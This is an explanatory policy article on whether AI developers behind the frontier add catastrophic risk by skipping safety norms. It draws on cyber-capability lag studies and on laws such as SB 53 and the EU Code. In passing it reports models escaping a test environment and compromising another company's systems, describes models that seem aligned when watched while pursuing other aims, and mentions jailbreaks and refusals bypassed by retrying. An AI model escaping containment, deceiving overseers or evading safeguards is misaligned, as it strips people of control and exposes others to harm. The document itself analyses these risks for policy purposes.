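# Does it matter for catastrophic risk when AI developers behind the frontier break safety norms?

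## Developers behind the frontier and the safety norms they may break

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and a larger number build models that reach the same abilities some months later. People who work on AI policy call the first group, and its models, the frontier. Since 2023, frontier companies have adopted precautions against their models contributing to a catastrophe, such as testing whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Several companies behind them take fewer of these precautions, or publish nothing about the ones they take. How much danger this adds depends on how far behind they are, what they release and to whom, and which precautions they leave out.

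### Who counts as behind

A lagging developer, or laggard, is one whose best model reaches a given level of capability some months after a frontier model did. The time in between is the lag, and one model can lag by different amounts in different skills. An example is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In cyber work, which means finding and exploiting software flaws, its nearest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also matched it to Opus 4.6 on its own narrow cyber tasks.

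The frontier includes models that few people can use. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software. Anthropic's own paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. When a frontier company restricts a model like this, a developer that is months behind may be the first to offer the same ability to everybody.

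Some laggards are near rivals that sell closed models. A closed model runs on computers that the company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The company can therefore watch for abuse, ban accounts and fix weaknesses after release, if it chooses to. Elon Musk's American company xAI is one such rival, and at times it has barely lagged. Around August 2026, its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an index of nine evaluations that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

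Other laggards publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that define how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Open-weight models are no longer necessarily far behind the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, both scored 60 on the same index.

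Other developers are far behind the frontier, with models that reach a level of ability several others already offer. It isn't always clear which developers belong in this group. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, chose companies for its index of safety practices, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the leaderboard the institute consulted, but the institute kept it in the index because of its continued investment. DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the selection date. A developer far behind the frontier may also publish its weights.

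### The norms

A safety norm is a precaution that leading developers commonly take or promise. Many of these norms appear in safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities require which precautions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

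Testing for dangerous capabilities comes first, because the other precautions depend on the results. The developer checks whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and often whether it could do AI research without people. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5.5 troubleshooting questions from 52 laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of twelve PhD scientists. Anthropic ran some tests of Claude Opus 4.7 on versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. A developer breaks this norm if it skips such tests, runs them so weakly that they miss what the model can do, or leaves them until after release.

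Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. All twelve frameworks include measures to prevent misuse of a released model. Developers that break this norm usually have safeguards, but weak ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some holes are normal, but a developer falls short of the norm when simple tricks defeat its safeguards or when it leaves known holes open.

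Eleven of the twelve frameworks also promise to protect the model's weights from theft by criminals or foreign governments. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company keeps this promise, because companies seldom disclose their security measures. The Future of Life Institute left weight security out of its assessment for that reason. The norm does not apply to models whose weights the developer has published.

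Publication is itself a norm. Besides the framework, developers customarily publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing what it can do and how they tested it. Frameworks matter most where they commit a company in advance. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. California, New York and Illinois have made part of this custom law by requiring large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new model. A company can break these norms by publishing nothing, publishing late, or violating its published policy.

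The last and least settled norm is care in internal use. Developers use new models internally before releasing them to customers. A careful developer tests the model first, limits what it can access and monitors what it does. Even the leading developers fall short here. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished "after some period of broad internal use".

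Defection means failing to follow one of these norms, whether or not the developer promised to follow it or broke any law. A single instance is a lapse. Chinese companies are subject to binding rules on algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the Future of Life Institute suggests that this may partly explain why they make few voluntary commitments. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so a Chinese developer can comply with every national law that applies to it and still defect.

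### Lapses in 2025 and 2026

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Researchers at two competitors objected in public. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes one at OpenAI, who pointed out that publishing such a card was customary even for DeepSeek, and one at Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless". The next month xAI published a safety policy, and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of its terms, according to the watchdog AI Lab Watch, whose finding Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, made public. For Grok 4.5, in 2026, xAI did issue a model card, and described its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities.

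Meta, also American, is a milder case. In 2025 it released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, though Özcan and colleagues add that the framework did not commit it to publishing one.

Z.ai left out more with GLM-5.2. It published no safety framework for the model, The Next Web reports, and the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or biology tasks with possible military or terrorist uses that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber part of the test. CAISI's findings were more mixed. It too found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it judged the model potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. Together, the two assessments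 suggest that GLM-5.2 has some safeguards, but weak ones.

Z.ai behaved differently two months later, when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It warned that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws to justify holding back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after that. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. They may not matter much, though, because according to CAISI anyone who runs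 an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

Single cases don't show how common lapses are. The broadest count comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian-language news article, that nine of the releases had published safety test results at launch and another 16 got them later, after a median of 42 days. The count covers only publication, so developers may have run tests without publishing them. It also starts two years before any company had a safety framework. Even allowing for both limitations, these developers had barely adopted a norm of publishing at launch.

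Frontier developers tend to keep safety norms, but there are exceptions, and critics accuse them of lapses as well. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it needed the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate independently for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the same group complained in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control.

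### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm too large for a society to absorb easily, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of essential infrastructure. An AI model could contribute to it in two main ways.

One risk is deliberate misuse, in which a person or group uses the model to build a biological or chemical weapon or mount a cyberattack. Developers try to define in advance how much help is too much. Under its framework, OpenAI places a model in the "High" category for biology and chemistry if the model gives novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help in creating a known threat. The higher "Critical" category covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

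The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot stop or correct it. This can happen without a malicious user, so some frameworks track whether a model could copy itself across servers and keep itself running, or whether it might appear to share its developers' aims when observed while secretly pursuing others. xAI and the South Korean company Naver both divide the risks in their frameworks into misuse and loss of control.

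The risk of misuse depends on who can get the capability. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only one model that complies, and will look for the most capable one they can get. Refusals by three careful companies' models do not protect the hospital if a fourth company offers an equally capable model that complies. A careless developer's model gives the attacker little if it is weaker than what they already have. When a developer behind the frontier breaks a safety norm, it adds to this risk if someone can then get more dangerous help than they could before. How far behind the developer is and whether it publishes its model's weights both directly affect this.

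The risk of losing control of an AI system depends on how its developer trained it, what the developer lets it do, and whether anyone would notice and could intervene if it misbehaved. One company's careful training and monitoring do not correct a flaw in the aims of another company's model. When a second company builds an equally capable system, it adds another opportunity for failure, and its system is no safer for having come later. Having few customers, or a model that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, does little to reduce this risk. A model can fail in this way even if its developer never releases it.

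A developer can improve its safeguards against misuse without improving its safeguards against loss of control, and vice versa. In May 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, which independently evaluates frontier models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Among the safety norms, refusal training and filters mainly guard against misuse, while care in internal use mainly guards against loss of control. Securing model weights guards against both, because a thief could misuse a stolen copy and the developer could no longer monitor it or switch it off.

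Estimating how much risk a lapse adds requires a baseline. The natural one is the same laggard building the same model at the same time but following the norm. Using a world in which the laggard built nothing would give a different answer. Compared with the natural baseline, and counting both routes, how much does total catastrophic risk change when a laggard breaks a norm that leaders keep?

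## The argument that a lagging developer's lapse adds little risk

One answer is that it hardly changes. By the time a laggard's model can do something dangerous, frontier models have been able to do it for months. The argument has four premises:

1. The capability already exists, because a frontier developer's model reached it first.
2. Careful deployment has revealed its dangers. The frontier developer tested its model, released it with safeguards and saw how people tried to abuse it.
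3. Defenders have had time to prepare, and they hold stronger models than the laggard's.
4. Anyone who wants harmful help has comparable sources for it.

If all four are true, a laggard that ignores a safety norm gives attackers little they didn't already have, and the risk of a catastrophe barely rises. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the core of this argument to open-weight models. It argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, and it recommends simplified evaluation and industry self-governance for open-weight releases well below the frontier. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which is itself a laggard.

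The argument assumes that the capability already exists elsewhere, which is almost true by definition when a developer is behind. But the assumption has to hold for the specific skill that creates the risk. GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber work than in general ability, and a model that trails in most skills could lead in one. A lagging developer that skips testing for dangerous capabilities can't know that it is behind in them, so the argument is weakest as a defense of developers that break the testing norm.

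Frontier developers do reveal dangers before others reach them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the case as an early example of dangerous capability and loss of control occurring together. Anyone now building a comparable model has had a warning. Ordinary deployment reveals less, because a company that watches people use a guarded model sees the attempts its filters catch but learns much less about what a determined group could do in a month without filters.

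### Marginal and absolute risk

The argument's conclusion is about marginal risk, which is the difference in risk between a world with a given act and the baseline, a comparison world without it:

marginal risk = risk with the lapse − risk in the baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and so provide little evidence for estimating the total. The two can differ greatly. If anyone can already download a model that helps people build a pathogen, a second such model may add almost no risk, even though the total is very high.

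A marginal risk can also look large or small depending on how people express it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The useful figure is therefore the number of extra deaths, or of extra catastrophes.

The practice of judging AI models this way comes largely from a dispute about open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers were describing dangers without asking what people could already do. For example, one study had found that open models gave accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step analysis in which the analyst identifies the threat and who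 poses it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

Their own trial analyses gave opposite results for two kinds of misuse. Open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same ones. They added a lot of risk when used to make fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and defences looked hard to build. So a model's marginal risk depends on the kind of misuse, and nobody can call it low in general.

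The argument also depends on when it is made. The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Z.ai's decision to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights suggests that even a lagging developer no longer counts on that balance holding.

The argument applies at most to misuse. Kapoor and colleagues limited their framework to known forms of misuse and left out scenarios in which AI systems take over. Estimating marginal risk also requires a baseline, which makes the method a bad fit for loss of control. For cyberattacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates and expert judgement to estimate the risk if attackers had no language models. Loss of control has no such baseline, since without an AI system there is nothing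 to lose control of. The premise about comparable sources is also irrelevant to loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user.

### One hundred would-be attackers

An invented example shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose that 100 people want to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding with unguarded help from an AI model and a 0.01 per cent chance without it.

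Frontier developers already sell models that could give this help, but they guard them. If the safeguards stop 95 of the 100 people, those 95 have the lower chance and the other five have the higher one. The expected number of catastrophes is

95 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.0145

Then a lagging developer releases an equally helpful model with no safeguards. All 100 people can use it, and the expected number of catastrophes rises to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The lapse has added 0.0855 to the total and made it nearly seven times as large, although the capability was already on the market.

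If the leaders' safeguards stop only ten people, the starting figure is 10 × 0.0001 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.091. The laggard's release again raises it to 0.1, but this time it has added only 0.009. In general,

added risk = people the leaders' safeguards stop × (chance with help − chance without help)

How much risk a lagging developer's lapse adds depends on how much help people can already get from the leaders' models. Safeguards may keep that help far below what the models are able to give, and the better those safeguards work, the more risk the lapse adds.

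These calculations assume that a laggard following the norm would have stopped the same 95 people. If its safeguards had different weaknesses, a few of the 95 would have got through even without the lapse, so the lapse would add somewhat less risk.

Two other changes to the example would also make the added risk small. The help might raise a person's chance of success only from 0.01 to 0.011 per cent. Or defenders might have used the lag to cut every attacker's chance by nine-tenths, whether or not the attacker had help.

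| Situation | Expected catastrophes without the lapse | With the lapse | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 95 people | 0.0145 | 0.1 | 0.0855 |
| Safeguards stop 10 people | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Safeguards stop 95, but the help hardly matters | 0.01005 | 0.011 | 0.00095 |
| Safeguards stop 95, and defences cut every chance by nine-tenths | 0.00145 | 0.01 | 0.00855 |

The argument therefore works only if leaders' safeguards leak badly, the capability does little harm, or defenders have largely finished preparing.

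Some leaders' safeguards can be bypassed, as Far.ai's jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest, and Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that closed models are safer. One frontier model with weak safeguards may be enough to give people a source of help comparable to the lagging developer's model. Still, a jailbreak takes some skill to find and may not work for long. Some leaders' safeguards are also much harder to bypass than others'. Anthropic's guarded models, for example, withstood the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3. The argument is weakest when a leader withholds a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, because the restriction then stops nearly everybody.

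Whether the help matters depends on the field. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But writing a protocol is far from making a virus. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. A lagging developer whose model has only now reached the mid-2025 level may therefore add little to this danger. The trial is less reassuring about better models and about people who already work in laboratories. Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles because an attacker can carry out a whole operation online.

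The example also unrealistically gives all 100 people the same chances. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with missing rungs, and a model may supply the missing rungs for one person but not for another. Safeguards probably stop clumsy people more often than skilled ones. Removing the safeguards adds less risk than the averages suggest if the clumsy people would mostly fail even with a model's help, but more if they lack only the expertise that the model supplies.

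The table shows that defences can shrink the added risk without removing it. How much progress defenders make during a lag depends on the attack. Anthropic argued in a July 2026 statement on open weights that biology may strongly favour attackers, since a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

The choice of baseline can change the answer as much as any of these facts. The unguarded laggard adds 0.09 expected catastrophes compared with a world without AI models, where the 100 people cause 0.01. It adds none compared with a world where another company already offers an equally capable unguarded model. If two laggards release such models at the same time, each can therefore truthfully say that its own lapse made no difference, given the other's, even though together they added 0.0855 expected catastrophes.

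Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in law. A worker falls ill after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five liable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that comparing each new model with whatever is already available can let total risk climb unnoticed.

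### Whether a second unguarded model adds nothing

A second unguarded model of the same ability doesn't change the total risk of misuse in the arithmetic, but it might in practice. GovAI identified three conditions that must hold for the total to stay the same: attackers must know about the existing unguarded model (awareness), be able to move to it with little trouble (low switching costs), and gain nothing extra from using the two models together (no complementarities). Williams and colleagues judged the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

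These conditions were written for a careful company that is considering weakening its safeguards because an equally capable rival has weaker ones, which some frontier companies' safety frameworks allow. In that case, a poorly guarded model is already on the market, and the question is whether another one matters. A lagging developer may be the first to offer the capability without safeguards, and its model may be less capable than the best models that have safeguards. Both differences affect how the conditions apply.

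GovAI worried that attackers might not know which model is the riskiest and might turn to a famous one instead. If so, a lapse by an obscure lagging developer would add less risk than a lapse by a famous leader. But the top lagging developers are no longer obscure, and the press covered GLM-5.3 precisely because it was good at hacking. Attackers' existing source of help is often a jailbreak that few people know and that stops working once the company fixes it. A widely reported model that complies without a jailbreak is much easier to find.

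Easy switching between models supports the claim that a lagging developer's lapse adds no risk if another model with weak safeguards already exists, because attackers could already have moved to that one. But if the lagging developer's model is the first with weak safeguards, easy switching makes the lapse worse, because attackers can quickly leave better-protected models for it. Switching to a closed model with weak safeguards may take no more than opening an account.

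Williams and colleagues expect the move from a closed model to an open-weight one to be harder. Tse and colleagues agree that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. But they add that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download and run. Users without the hardware may be able to use a company that hosts open-weight models, and the original developer does not see what they do there.

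The argument assumes that a laggard's model doesn't complement the leaders' models, and this is the condition that fails most clearly. An attacker could take the hard but innocent-looking parts of a project to the strongest guarded model, and the few openly harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. The laggard's model then needs to be good enough only for the parts that the leaders' models reject. This weakens the premise about comparable sources, because each model supplies something the other does not. The gap in ability between the two models also protects people less than it seems to.

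The argument is strongest when a laggard joins several developers who already offer the same capability without safeguards, and people know about those alternatives and can easily use them. It is weakest for the first laggard to offer the capability without safeguards, but the label "behind the frontier" obscures this difference because it covers both cases.

### Laws and policies that exempt less capable models

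Several laws and proposals set lighter requirements for developers that are small or behind the frontier. California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives the most explicit reason. Its findings include the aim of alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA legal database, 2025).

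The law uses two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report to the state on the risks of internal use. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer below the computing threshold has none of these duties.

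California's legislators did not fully accept the argument, though. They also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then call for further legislation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can get in similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A company the law covers can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information its model gave was already available.

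New York has moved towards California's approach. Its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, originally also covered models built by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This applied only if the developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law drops this clause and defines large developers by the same $500 million in revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

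The removal of the distillation clause may matter more for laggards than the revenue figure does. Anthropic says distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. A distilled model could therefore be nearly as capable as the leaders' models and still take fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they assumed the duties would apply to only about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might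 pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

The Code also has a clause on "similarly safe or safer models", which sounds like the laggard's argument but is much narrower. A company can use it to skip independent outside evaluation of a model, and some later access for evaluators and report updates, by comparing the model with a reference model. The main conditions are these:

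- The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable.
- The company must know the reference model in detail. The Code takes this for granted with the company's own models, and otherwise requires access to everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
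- The company must know of no difference in safeguards, abilities or tendencies that could materially increase the risk.

A lagging developer with weaker safeguards than the reference model's would fail the last condition, and one that cited a rival's closed model would usually fail the condition on detailed knowledge. In *The EU Code of Practice*, the risk-management specialist Siméon Campos explains the clause with the example of a company that releases three sizes of model at once. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the smaller ones similar safeguards, it has little left to do for those. The clause therefore depends on comparing models with their safeguards in place, as the 100-attacker example also requires.

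Another provision of the Code comes closer to the laggard's argument. A company need not protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable as far as misuse goes, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model when a more capable one is available to everyone with no safeguard in the way.

Anthropic also supports exemptions. In its July statement, it called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The next month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had tried to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. His examples were SB 53's exemption and lighter tests for models behind the frontier.

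### Distance from the frontier or absolute capability

The best reason for these exemptions is cost. Much of the work of evaluating a model takes about as long for a small company as for a large one. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, and evaluation staff should have a relevant doctorate or comparable experience. OpenAI can easily afford this, but a specialist evaluation team would be a serious burden for a start-up working on the scale of Meta's Llama 2 models, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate cost about $6 million in computing to train. If the burden drives such companies out of the field, whatever risk they posed goes away, but the public also loses their products and research.

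Amodei also presents exemptions as a way to leave room for challengers, since he believes that AI tends to concentrate power in the companies with the most computing power. Another argument is that regulators have limited time. The drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, even assuming it would oversee only a handful of companies. An official who spends a month on a model that adds nothing to anyone's abilities has less time for models that do.

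These reasons are strong for models that can't do much harm. They apply less to publishing basic facts and reporting incidents, which cost far less than a full programme of testing. SB 53 partly reflects this by still requiring smaller frontier developers to meet the cheaper duties. However, a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, because it only indicates whether the company can afford precautions.

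A harder choice is whether to set a threshold by distance from the frontier or by absolute capability. A relative threshold covers only the best models of the day, or those within some margin of them. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and directs attention to abilities that nobody has dealt with before. But a model can fall out of coverage without becoming any safer. Suppose that the leaders in the 100-attacker example release a far stronger model, guarded as well as the last one. The laggard is now further behind, but its unguarded model still raises 95 people's chances from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Distance from the frontier is not in the formula. It reduces the added risk only to the extent that defenders have used the time, or that other unguarded sources have already added the same risk.

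An absolute threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" category for biology, still applies to a model with a dangerous capability after that capability becomes common. However, evaluators must measure the capability directly, which takes time and money, and the threshold will cover more and smaller developers as training gets cheaper. Computing power is a substitute that is easy to measure, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and distillation increases this gain.

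Tse and colleagues suggest a good reason to adjust an absolute threshold over time. They would judge a model's capability together with who can use it, in what setting, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same capability could then become acceptable once defences were in place. By the same reasoning, they would treat open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because an open release reaches everyone from casual users to well-funded teams, and nobody can choose who gets access. They combine this approach with the lighter measures for releases well below the frontier, but the two rules will conflict whenever an old capability remains dangerous.

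Anthropic's position contains the same tension. Its July statement referred to "sufficiently capable" models, which is an absolute standard. A month later, Amodei wrote a post approving of testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, which is a relative standard. The two standards cover much the same models as long as only the newest can do serious harm. They will cover different models as the frontier advances and dangerous abilities become common among models well behind it.

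California will face this choice from January 2027, when the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that "frontier model" keeps applying to models at the frontier. If legislators raise the computing threshold as the leading developers advance, the law will stop covering models with the abilities it covers today, even if no one has found a defence against them.

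## How far behind lagging developers are

The lag limits how long defenders have to prepare. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about two to ten months behind the frontier. The estimates differ because researchers test different skills, measure the lag to different end points, and disagree about what counts as catching up.

### How researchers calculate a lag

Researchers give the same tests to the lagging model and to earlier frontier models. They then find the earliest frontier model that scored at least as high, and subtract one release date from the other:

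lag = release date of the lagging model − release date of the earliest frontier model with an equal or higher score

This calculation measures how long ago the frontier was at the laggard's current level, not how soon the laggard will reach today's frontier.

It can also make a laggard look closer than it is. Frontier models improve in jumps, so the first one to beat a given score may beat it by a wide margin. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the technical author Raschka (2026), puts Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o had come out 71 days earlier. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out that December, about seven months after GPT-4o.

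### The British institute's cyber tests

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most detailed study of the lag in a dangerous skill. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared them with closed models from the previous year.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites or breaking cryptography. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited a technical person with little knowledge of cybersecurity, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight suited an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt.

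GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Those two models came out on 5 February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was 131 days, or just over four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025. Its lag on this test was therefore 204 days, or nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven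 months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

AISI therefore gives the lag as 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall on them for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The four-month figure better fits skilled attackers, who can do the planning themselves and use a model for single steps. Attackers with little skill need a model that can manage the whole attack, and the lag for that was longer.

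The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. Repeated runs help a great deal with steps that a model completes occasionally, but not with steps it can never do. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models, so real costs may vary.

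Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering software, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

The study probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because AISI did not tune its methods to them. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would find a well-defended network harder. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the February frontier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and the study does not predict how quickly open-weight models will match them.

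### Whether open-weight models have caught up with Claude Mythos Preview

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out a month after GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit for each. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the top American models averaged 76 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious exploits let the attacker run any code on the target. The top American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

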